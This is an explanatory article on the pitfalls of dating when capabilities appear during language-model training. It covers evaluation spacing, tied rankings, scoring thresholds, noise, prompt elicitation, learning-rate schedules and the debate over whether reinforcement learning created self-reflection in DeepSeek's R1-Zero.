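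In practice, different measurements are often taken on different schedules. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs of 46 updates. The researchers recorded training statistics at every update, including how often a group of sampled attempts contained both successes and failures, but ran a benchmark only every five updates. If the benchmark score improved at update 11 and one of the training statistics changed at update 12, the improvement would first show at update 15, apparently three updates after the change in the statistic. Comparing the two only at updates when the benchmark ran avoids this reversal.

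Billa trained six small language models, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight kinds of task such as sorting and multiplication, and looked for internal changes that came before a model learned a task. One measure was how much the weight changes called for by different examples pointed in the same direction. In the smallest model, Billa took this measure at 206 checkpoints, as many as for accuracy. In the 85-million-parameter model, Billa took it at only 37 checkpoints, compared with 256 for accuracy, so a change in the measure could seem to follow a capability that it really preceded. This problem does not affect Billa's conclusion that the measure usually changes too late to give a warning, because that conclusion relies on the smallest model.

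### Several interventions and delayed effects

If several interventions begin between two tests, the tests cannot show which of them began before the capability arose. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical run also starts reinforcement learning at step 10,500. A capability first detected at step 12,000 may have arisen before both interventions, between them, or after both. If the onset is equally likely anywhere in the interval, the chances are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%, respectively. With n interventions at different steps, the interval has n + 1 parts, and the developer needs a boundary evaluation before each intervention to tell which part contains the onset.

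Even the right order can lead to the wrong explanation if an intervention takes time to have an effect. Suppose fine-tuning starts at step 9,000 and gradually teaches a skill that first works at step 11,000, while reinforcement learning starts at step 10,500. Testing at every step would correctly show that the skill appeared after reinforcement learning began, but the developer could still wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning produced it. To identify the cause, the developer would need a comparison run without reinforcement learning.

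Chance also affects how long a skill takes to appear. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten Pythia runs of one size. If all ten had switched to new data at the same step, some might have learned a task before the switch and others after it. Even if a developer establishes the order of two events perfectly in one run, the order may be different in the next.

### Three verdicts

Comparing the timing of a capability and an intervention requires both ends of the capability's onset interval, which runs from a, the last evaluation without the capability, to b, the first with it. If the intervention begins just after step x, an evaluation of the checkpoint at step x counts as coming before it. The comparison then has three possible results.

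| Verdict | Condition | When the intervention began, for an onset between 8,000 and 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The capability came before the intervention | b is at or before x | Step 12,000 or later |
| The capability came after the intervention | a is at or after x | Step 8,000 or earlier |
| Undetermined | x is between a and b | Between steps 8,000 and 12,000 |

Dating events by first detection amounts to replacing every "undetermined" verdict with "after". All the errors come from these replacements, because the other two verdicts are always right under the original assumptions.

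The same reasoning applies to patients. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022), a text on the analysis of event times, gives the example of a patient who lacks a blood marker at month 2 and has it at the next examination, in month 5. If the patient had started a new drug at month 3, we could not tell whether the marker appeared before the drug was started. A second patient still lacks the marker at the last examination, in month 9, so the interval in which it could appear starts at month 9 and has no upper end. Likewise, if a model has not shown a capability by its last test, any later appearance will come after every intervention that began before that test.

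An imprecise date can be enough to establish which of two events came first. The persona vectors in Apertus could have arisen at any point in the first 210 billion training tokens, but fine-tuning began after 15 trillion, so the vectors must have come first.

In another example, Billa tracked how many dimensions a model's internal activity effectively used for a given task. In all the models, this number fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it recovered by step 1,000 for a set of logic puzzles on which accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000. The recovery clearly came before the rise in accuracy, but the lead may be much shorter than the 49,000 or so steps Billa gives, because accuracy was already 24% at step 50,000. The order is also less informative than it seems, because the fall happened early for every task Billa tested and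 so would precede anything the model learned late.

Capability A appeared before capability B if the first test that showed A was no later than the last test that failed to show B. If the intervals in which A and B could have appeared overlap, the order is undetermined, but the intervals still limit how far apart the two could have appeared. In the reward example, the model learned to solve the problems between steps 5,000 and 10,000, and the reward began to climb at step 7,000. The model could have learned to solve them anywhere from 2,000 steps before the climb began to 3,000 steps after.

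Estimating how likely each order is requires an assumption about when events happen between evaluations. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (2025) faces a similar problem in estimating how long people test positive for the virus, because both the start and the end fall at unknown points between two tests. Its calculation assumes that infection is equally likely at any time and adds up the probabilities for every possible starting day. In model training, a similar assumption would presuppose that an intervention has no effect on when a capability appears. If the intervention causes the capability, onset is more likely after it than before it.

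### Why "undetermined" does not mean "simultaneous"

Two events that share an onset interval occurred less than D steps apart, but not necessarily at the same time. With tests every 4,000 steps, either event could have come first by almost 4,000 steps.

When two capabilities are first detected at the same checkpoint, one appeared before the other, but nobody knows which. Corsi and Urbano (2024) distinguish this kind of tie from a true one in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, a paper on comparing search results. In statistics, a tie usually represents lost information of this kind, whereas two athletes who tie for second place in a sports ranking really do share it.

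Events whose order is undetermined are not necessarily simultaneous. Suppose event A occurred between steps 0 and 2,000, B between 1,000 and 3,000, and C between 2,000 and 4,000. The order of A and B is undetermined, and so is the order of B and C. If "undetermined" meant "simultaneous", A and C would have to be simultaneous too, but A certainly came before C.

Billa writes that on easy tasks the internal change and the new ability happen at the same time. This has some support, because the fall in dimensions lasted hundreds of steps and the models learned many easy tasks during it. However, the early checkpoints were 100 steps apart, and some models had already passed the accuracy threshold for comparing two numbers by step 100, so there is no way to tell which change began first in those models.

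Baherwani and colleagues faced a similar limit. A capability appeared between the same two checkpoints as the attention patterns it depends on, so they could not tell from the checkpoints which came first. But they also had evidence that did not depend on timing. When they inserted the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the capability appeared into the one just before it, changing up to 16 attention heads, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance.

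### The Implicit Curriculum study

Ties matter especially when researchers compare many capabilities at once. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, under which different language models learn skills in much the same order during pre-training, with simple skills learned before the skills built from them.

Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that combine simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and LLM360. They describe nine models, but their main comparison also includes a tenth, Pythia 2.8B, so it has 45 pairs of models instead of 36.

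Liu and colleagues took about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens. They give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. For Pythia, which trained on only 300 billion tokens, the spacing would be about 15 billion. They expected this spacing to be fine enough to show the order of the skills. But if a model learned two skills 10 billion tokens apart, the chance that both would first appear at the same checkpoint would be 50% at a spacing of 20 billion tokens and 80% at 50 billion.

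The researchers counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a threshold. They compared the resulting orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then repeated the comparison with other definitions of when a skill is learned.

| Skill counts as learned at | Pairs of models | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
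|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy (main result) | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50% accuracy | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

All the skills in a given model are tested on the same schedule, so the spacing can't have reversed the order of any two skills, only made them tie. Each model has 91 skills but only about 21 possible dates, which are the 20 checkpoints and a single final date for every skill the model never learned. Even if the skills were spread as evenly as possible across these dates, 154 of the 4,095 pairs would tie. The real number is probably much higher, since skills are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but Liu and colleagues don't report it.

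Ties can push the correlation up or down. Suppose two models learn 90 skills in three waves of 30. Each wave contains the same skills in both models, but the orders within a wave are unrelated. With exact dates, the correlation would average 0.89. If each wave falls between two checkpoints, all its skills tie, and the usual formula, which gives tied items the average of their ranks, returns 1. If the two models instead learn all 90 skills in the same order, but the waves tie in only one of them, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.94.

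Corsi and Urbano describe an alternative that averages the result over every possible order of the tied items. In the first example, this would give 0.89 instead of 1. They also warn against breaking ties by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order, because it puts the tied items in the same order in both rankings and makes the rankings look more alike than they are.

The three-wave example also shows that two models can have a high correlation without agreeing on much detail. If they agreed only on which half of the skills came first, the correlation would still be about 0.75. The mean of 0.81 is therefore good evidence for a broad shared order, from copying text through changing word forms and translation to multi-step arithmetic, but it provides little evidence about the order of skills that are close together. *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026)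 makes a related point about patients whom doctors lose track of before the event being studied. When all the event times are known exactly, only one order fits the data, but a patient last seen without the event while four others were still under observation could take any of five places. Similarly, ten skills that tie at one checkpoint could have appeared in any of more than 3.6 million orders.

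Skills that neither of two models learned can raise the correlation between their learning orders. Twelve of the composite tasks require an answer spelled backward, and Liu and colleagues note that models usually scored zero on such compositions throughout training. If two models failed all twelve and learned the other 79 skills in unrelated orders, the correlation would still average about 0.34. This would reflect a real similarity in what the models can't do, but not in the order in which they learned the other skills.

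This may also help explain why the correlation fell so much when Liu and colleagues used a share of each model's own best score. They attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. But this definition also gives almost every skill an emergence date, because a model always reaches the required share of its own best score unless that score is zero. The large shared group at the end mostly disappears, which removes some of the agreement. Reporting the correlation for only the skills that both models learned would show how much each explanation contributes.

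Liu and colleagues also tested whether composite skills appear no earlier than their components, and found that they did in 54 of 76 cases. Ties count as successes under this rule, so the order may be undetermined in some of the 54 cases, and they do not report how many. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one of its components, and in 3 cases before both.

These 22 exceptions are more informative than the ties, because a shared schedule can't produce them. Either the models really passed the composite test first, or the scores were noisy. The three strongest exceptions all involve finding a first letter, and the wording of the tests may partly explain them. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the simple task is to give the first letter of a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks require the first letter of a single word. A model might be able to find the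 first letter of a word before it can find the first letter of a sentence, in which case the simple task was not really a component of the composite one.

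## How the test itself shifts the apparent date

The formulas so far apply only to a test that never gives a wrong result. Real results also depend on the scoring rule, the number of questions, the prompt and the state of the training run at the checkpoint. Any of these can shift the apparent onset by thousands of steps, and evaluating every checkpoint would not correct the shift.

### Scoring rules and thresholds

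An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose the model in the hypothetical run is learning to add. At step 2,000, its chance of getting any one digit of the answer right is 10%, no better than guessing, and this chance rises steadily to 100% at step 11,000. If errors in different digits are independent, the chance of getting all five digits of an answer right is the per-digit chance raised to the fifth power.

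| Step | Single digits correct | Five-digit answers fully correct | Ten-digit answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 30% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 9,000 | 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| 11,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the developer counts the capability as present once a score reaches 50%, it seems to appear at step 6,000 when the score is the share of correct digits, and at about step 9,700 when the score is the share of fully correct five-digit answers. Fine-tuning began at step 9,000, so the choice of score determines whether the capability seems to appear before or after that point, even with a test at every step. The threshold also affects the date. If the developer required only 20% of five-digit answers to be fully correct, the date would be about step 8,250, before fine-tuning.

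Both scores are correct. The all-or-nothing score is a better measure of whether anyone could rely on the answers, because a model that gets half the digits right can't add. But the graded score shows that the model had been improving at the same pace since step 2,000, which makes it much less likely that fine-tuning produced the skill.

In an influential 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models come from the researcher's choice of metric. Quanta Magazine describes their example of addition problems, in which larger models got more and more of the digits right, so what had looked like a sudden ability to add became a gradual improvement.

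Later researchers found that some jumps remain when the metric changes. The reply by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, is especially relevant to dating capabilities because it covers checkpoints within training runs. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. They plotted scores on 12 sets of tasks against pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token.

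Scores improved smoothly from the start on eight of the test sets. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four included MMLU (four-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese test with two graded measures. The probability the model gave to the correct option started to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The other measure, the Brier score, sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. It began to fall earlier, which might make the onset seem earlier too.

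Du and colleagues explain why a falling Brier score doesn't necessarily show that a model has gained a capability. On a question with four options, a model that does no better than chance scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of 25%. If it gives one option a probability of 100%, it scores 0 when that option is correct and 2 when it isn't, or 1.5 on average. Its score can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by spreading probability more evenly across the options. In the study, scores fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold, so dating the capability to the first fall in the Brier score would have put it too early.

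In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) also found that training runs split into two groups even under a graded score. They trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, one group did well on the longer numbers and the other did badly.

To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the loss on the worst token of each answer. An answer is fully correct only if its worst token is correct, but this loss changes continuously, so it can't create a jump by itself. The two groups remained. This shows that a graded score doesn't always smooth out a jump, but not that any one run improved suddenly, because they compared separate runs rather than successive checkpoints.

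The delay that an all-or-nothing score adds to a capability's apparent date therefore depends on how gradually the model acquires the capability. The delay was 3,700 steps in the addition example and close to zero on MMLU. A developer can tell which case applies by computing both kinds of score from the same checkpoints.

### False and missed onsets from noise

A test with a limited number of questions gives a noisy score. A model that guesses on 100 four-choice questions gets 25% right on average, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. Scores of 22% and 30% could easily come from the same guessing model. If the developer counts the capability as present when the model gets at least 33 questions right, a guessing model will pass slightly less than 5% of the time.

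That is a small risk for one test, but a developer who evaluates many checkpoints takes it many times. With 20 independent tests and a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false onset is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

A denser schedule makes this worse. The chance is 40% with 10 tests and over 99% with 100.

False onsets also mean that first detection can date a capability too early, contrary to the earlier result. Suppose a model passes the test by guessing at step 8,000, then learns the skill through fine-tuning after step 9,000. Because the capability is recorded at step 8,000, the developer wrongly concludes that fine-tuning didn't contribute to it.

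Requiring two passes in a row makes false detections much less likely. A guessing model has a 0.05², or 0.25%, chance of passing two given tests, and about a 4.4% chance of passing two in a row anywhere in a series of 20. Billa's rule of three consecutive checkpoints is stricter still. But a model with a weak but real capability also has to pass more than once. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the capability, two in a row will both detect it only 64% of the time.

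These figures assume that the tests are independent, but they usually are not, because developers tend to reuse the same questions. Neighboring checkpoints have similar weights, so a model that guessed a question right at one checkpoint will often give the same answer at the next. If the guesses never changed, the chance of a false onset over 20 tests would be only 5%, but a model that passed once by luck would pass every time, so a second pass would not help rule out luck.

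A lopsided answer key can have the same effect. If option C is correct for 33 of the 100 questions, a model that always picks C will pass at every checkpoint. Using new questions at each checkpoint, or reordering the options, would expose this. Du and colleagues found that the correct answers in MMLU and the Chinese test were spread evenly over the four options. Repeating the same questions at the same checkpoint is less useful, because it averages out only the randomness in how the model samples its answers.

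Too few questions can also delay detection. Suppose a model has started to learn and its true accuracy is 30%. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 33%, it has about a 29% chance of passing. With 1,000 questions, the developer could lower the pass mark to 27.4% (274 correct answers) and still keep the false-positive rate below 5%. The same model would then have about a 97% chance of passing.

If accuracy starts at 25% and rises by one percentage point every 1,000 steps, a single 100-question test is more likely to miss the improvement than to detect it for about the first 7,500 steps. With 1,000 questions, that period falls to about 2,400 steps. A boundary evaluation with too few questions could miss a capability that was already developing before the intervention. Testing more checkpoints won't fix this unless the developer combines their results, so developers need to choose the number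 of questions when they plan the schedule.

### Capabilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit

A model can also fail a test because the prompt doesn't bring out what it can do. The clearest measurement of the resulting delay is in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The test was to generate small blue circles, which were missing from the training data. A separate classifier judged whether the circles had the right size and color.

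At a series of checkpoints, Park and colleagues tried to get the model to produce small blue circles in three ways. The first was an ordinary prompt in the same form as in training. The second, which they call overprompting, exaggerated the color in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The third, a latent intervention, directly changed the model's internal activity by adding or subtracting the components that represent a concept such as "blue".

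With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached about 100% accuracy after around 8,000 steps, while others never did. With either of the other methods, all five runs could produce the images from about step 6,000. If someone had changed the training data at step 7,000, ordinary prompts would have shown the capability only after the change, even though the runs already had it before. Testing with ordinary prompts at every step would not have corrected this error.

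By about step 6,000, the model had apparently learned to combine size and color to make small blue circles, and it spent the later steps learning to connect the prompt to that ability. The interventions do not seem to have supplied this ability themselves, since the same methods failed at earlier checkpoints and two quite different methods began to work at about the same step. In a further experiment, Park and colleagues put the final model's prompt-processing part into earlier checkpoints. In runs that eventually responded to ordinary prompts, this also worked from about the same step as the other methods.

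The delay can be much longer. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset and asked for women wearing hats, a combination the model had not seen. Latent interventions started to work at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after two million.

Another experiment hid the color word in half of the training prompts for one combination of shape and color. Overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps. With ordinary prompts, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 steps.

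These are small image models, and Park and colleagues drew most of their evidence from simple artificial pictures. They suggest that other generative models also have hidden capabilities, but the experiments don't show how common such capabilities are in language models or how long they stay hidden. Latent interventions also require knowing which internal direction represents the concept, which is harder to identify for a skill such as planning than for the color blue.

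A more ordinary version of the problem does occur in large language models. In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the training of a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens. They tracked its scores on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions, under several protocols. In one, the model saw three examples, then continued from the first lines of a function. In others, it received an instruction, with or without those lines filled in, and with three examples or none. Both the scores and the ranking of the protocols changed from checkpoint to checkpoint.

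If the best protocol changes during training, a developer who uses only one can mistake a change in how the model responds to that format for a change in its programming ability. Cai and colleagues therefore take the highest score from all the protocols at each checkpoint. This reduces the risk of missing a capability but increases the risk of a false onset. With five independent protocols, each with a 5% false-positive rate, a model without the capability would pass at least one 23% of the time. Protocols that share the same questions are not independent, so their combined rate would be lower. The pass mark has to be higher to compensate, and the set of protocols has to stay the same throughout the run.

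The number of attempts allowed per problem also affects when a capability seems to appear. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will usually fail if it gets only one, but with 16 attempts it has a 56% chance of solving the problem at least once. In *EvoLM*, a study of more than 100 small language models, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested several before and after reinforcement learning. Using its single most likely answer, one model with a billion parameters solved 12.8% of the math problems before reinforcement learning and 17.5% afterward. But with 16 sampled answers per problem, it solved 34.5% even before reinforcement learning.

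The model could therefore probably solve some problems, at least occasionally, before it seemed to learn them during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may still have added some ability, because the 16-attempt score also rose, to 45.1%. But when Qi and colleagues extended reinforcement learning in a separate experiment, the 16-attempt score started to drop after four passes through the data, while single-answer accuracy kept improving until somewhere between eight and sixteen passes.

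Allowing many attempts works only if lucky answers are rare, so it is unsuitable for four-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning created self-reflection depends partly on how many answers researchers sampled from the original models.

### What fine-tuning can reveal

A model that has only been pre-trained may not answer a question at all. When someone asked for a dinner recommendation in one of Cai and colleagues' pilot runs, the model switched to a multiple-choice exercise about whether a sentence made sense, and then solved it. The researchers traced this to poorly filtered synthetic questions. A test of food knowledge would have scored the reply as wrong, regardless of what the model had learned about food.

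Fine-tuning can raise a score just by teaching the model to answer in the expected format. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a test but uses the right format only 10% of the time. If the two are independent, it scores 6%. If fine-tuning teaches it to use the format every time, the score rises to 60%, although the model has learned no new answers. A boundary evaluation doesn't prevent this rise from being mistaken for a new capability, because the model does fail the test just before fine-tuning begins.

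Zhao and colleagues observed format failures of this kind in a language model with 500 million parameters. They reset its last layers to random values and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 random starts for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to 0%. At 10%, some still scored close to 0%, while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models did roughly as well as guessing or better.

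A model that guesses at random in the right format should score about 25% on a four-choice test, so a score close to 0% suggests a problem with the format of its answers. The models that scored near zero were failing to give valid answers, so their scores were a poor measure of what they knew. If a model goes from 2% before fine-tuning to 60% after it, at least some of the increase comes from learning the format.

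Developers can avoid much of this problem by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers instead of asking it to write one. Probabilities don't fully solve it, though. When Zhao and colleagues used the loss instead of accuracy, the models trained on the 10% mixture still fell into two distinct groups, probably because a model that is unlikely to answer with a letter at all gives a low probability even to the correct one.

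Fine-tuning can also serve as a test. Cai and colleagues applied the same brief fine-tuning to a series of pre-training checkpoints, using 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following examples, and compared the checkpoints' scores before and after.

| Pre-training steps | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 123,000 to 210,000 | stayed near 61 | rose from 65.34 to 66.83 |
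| 243,000 to 345,000 | stayed between 64 and 66 | rose from 70.54 to 72.93 |

The two columns come from different sets of benchmarks, so only the trends are comparable. A developer who looked only at the first column would conclude that the model had stopped learning. Of the 13 checkpoints that Cai and colleagues compared up to step 210,000, the last ranked sixth before fine-tuning and first afterward.

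Every checkpoint within an interval received the same fine-tuning, so the rise in the last column should come from pre-training. It is harder to tell whether pre-training had given the model skills that the ordinary tests didn't elicit or had made it quicker to learn new ones from the examples. Several billion tokens of worked problems are enough to teach a model something, so the rise is weaker evidence of a hidden capability than Park and colleagues' overprompting, which leaves the weights unchanged.

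Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so they also warn against reading much into small differences between neighboring checkpoints, which could be noise. The overall trend is safer to rely on, since the score rose at four of the five steps from one checkpoint to the next in the first interval.

### Unfinished learning-rate schedules

While the learning rate is high, the large updates from successive batches of text partly work against each other. Lowering the rate toward the end of training lets the weights settle, which often improves scores. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run has not had this benefit, so it may do worse than a finished model trained on the same amount of text.

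Qi and colleagues measured the difference in models with a billion parameters. They trained one model on 20 billion tokens and another on 40 billion, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. They compared these with checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a run that continued to 160 billion. They gave all four models the same fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, then tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 16 answers was right.

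| Model | Language tasks before fine-tuning | MATH Level 1, 16 attempts | MATH Level 2, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run, 20 billion tokens | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion of 160 billion | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| Complete run, 40 billion tokens | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion of 160 billion | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

The complete runs did better in every comparison. On the language tasks, which involve choosing the most plausible answer or continuation, the difference was less than half a percentage point. On the math problems, it was between 2.5 and 8.6 points. MATH has 437 test problems at Level 1 and 894 at Level 2, so the standard error of each difference is about 2 points. The choice of problems can't easily explain three of the four math gaps, but the smallest could be noise. With only one answer per problem, the scores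 were too low to show much. At 20 billion tokens, for example, the complete run solved 12 Level 1 problems and the checkpoint solved 11.

Suppose a researcher counts the skill as present once a model solves 15% of the Level 1 problems in 16 attempts. The complete run meets this standard with 20 billion tokens, while the longer run falls short at 40 billion, so the skill seems to need more than twice as much text in the longer run. More frequent checkpoints would show more precisely when the longer run meets the standard, but it would still do so later than the complete run.

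The later date correctly describes what the model could do at that point in the longer run, but it is a misleading estimate of how much text a model needs to acquire the skill, or of what a developer would get by stopping there and finishing the schedule.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to both the missing reduction in learning rate and data repetition, but their comparison does not separate the two. They trained one model for each condition, so differences between runs may also explain part of the gap.

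Du and colleagues' work suggests how the learning rate might have this effect. They trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended when the text did. Models with the same pre-training loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training text. If lowering the learning rate reduces the loss, it could push a model past the threshold for a capability without any new kind of data. Comparing checkpoints by loss instead of step count would then remove much of the distortion. However, Qi and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation neatly, because models with nearly equal scores on the language tasks differed widely on the math problems.

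An unfinished schedule may also have contributed to the flat scores that Cai and colleagues saw. They held the learning rate constant for almost all of the first 11.5 trillion tokens, and the high rate may have kept some progress from showing in the scores. Fine-tuning often ends with a lower learning rate, which might have revealed some of that progress. But fine-tuning doesn't reliably make up for an unfinished schedule, since Qi and colleagues still found the gap between models that had all received the same fine-tuning.

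A wrong explanation is most likely when developers lower the learning rate and change the data at the same time, as the Apertus team did. In the EvoLM experiment, both kinds of model had trained on ordinary web text, yet their scores differed by up to 8.6 points. This suggests that finishing the learning-rate schedule could raise math scores even without better data.

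## Did reinforcement learning create self-reflection?

Self-reflection here means that a language model questions or revises its own reasoning partway through an answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed in *DeepSeek-R1* that this behavior had emerged in its model R1-Zero during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained. Two months later, other researchers found self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base itself.

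In the dispute that followed, people often conflated three claims: that the base model could not reflect, that reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent, and that reflection improved the answers. Finding reflection in the base model refutes only the first. Reinforcement learning might still have made rare reflection common, and that reflection might or might not have improved the answers.

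### What DeepSeek measured

At each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Answers earned a reward for being correct and for using the required format, but not for reflecting. The algorithm then subtracted the average reward for the question from each answer's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score, so a word such as "wait" becomes more likely if it occurs mostly in correct answers, whether or not it helped make them correct.

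DeepSeek's best-known evidence for self-reflection is an answer the model gave partway through training. While solving an equation with nested square roots, it interrupted itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the R1 models, describes the "aha moment" as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text. DeepSeek's revised paper defines it more narrowly, as a sudden increase in the use of "wait" during reflection.

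The supporting counts are in the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek tracked ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "however" and "but", over the run's 10,400 steps. Their combined count rose five- to sevenfold from the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

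The total rose five- to sevenfold, so it was not zero at the start, although the counted words include "but" and "however", which are common in any text. The counts also aren't adjusted for the length of the answers, which grew greatly. In a later comparison on 500 mathematics questions, R1-Zero's correct answers were about eight times as long as its base model's. If the answers DeepSeek counted grew as much, the ten words together became no more common per line of text.

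Length alone can't explain why "wait" went from almost never appearing to appearing often, but a higher limit on answer length might have contributed. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and performance jumped as a result. DeepSeek dates the spikes in "wait" only to "after step 8000", so they could have begun before or after the change. Even if they began before it, the longer answers would have raised the later counts. The jump in length also seems to conflict with DeepSeek's statement that the model's thinking time grew solely through its own adaptation and not from outside changes.

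DeepSeek measured the starting model's accuracy, which was 15.6% on the 2024 AIME problems. For reflection, however, it compared later steps with the start of reinforcement learning and described no separate test of the base model. Anyone with enough hardware could run the missing boundary evaluation of reflection, because DeepSeek had published the base model's weights.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

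Liu, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025). They gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to DeepSeek-V3-Base, using the same prompt template as DeepSeek, and sampled eight answers per question at each of several temperatures (settings that control how random the sampling is). To find reflection, they searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and separately asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each answer. They combined the two methods because each made mistakes that the other could catch.

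DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what Liu and colleagues call a decent amount of self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Without a template, this model was the least likely of those tested to answer the question instead of continuing the text, so a boundary evaluation that used no template could easily have missed the self-reflection.

The study shows that the base model could reflect, but it is less informative about how often it did. It counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of its eight answers did. If only 2% of answers contained reflection, and answers were independent, about 15% of questions would count. The study also left "wait" off its list of phrases because the word caused too many false positives, so it gives no rate for the word DeepSeek based its "aha moment" on.

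The base model may have learned to reflect by imitation. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, peer review led DeepSeek to add details about its training data and to describe the model in less human terms. In the supplement, DeepSeek explains that the pre-training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces, which are solutions that show the reasoning steps.

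In April 2025, researchers at the company Essential AI looked further back, at checkpoints from pre-training, in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*. They tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, spaced as evenly as the published checkpoints allowed. They gave each checkpoint a problem followed by reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. Some tests used the tested model's own wrong reasoning, and others used correct reasoning in which another model had planted errors.

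Across six kinds of problem and 40 checkpoints, the models showed reflection on planted errors at least once in 231 of the 240 combinations, and on their own errors in 154. Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.76 across the tasks with the logarithm of pre-training compute.

One instance is an easy threshold to meet when a test set contains up to 9,070 problems. The sets based on the models' own errors were much smaller, between 41 and 988 problems, and contained only problems that every checkpoint of a given model size had got wrong, which may explain much of the lower count. Essential AI also counted every correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentioned an error. A model that ignored the planted reasoning and solved the problem afresh would count, so accuracy may have risen partly because the models got better at solving the problems. But the researchers also tracked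 explicit acknowledgments of error, which became more common as pre-training went on.

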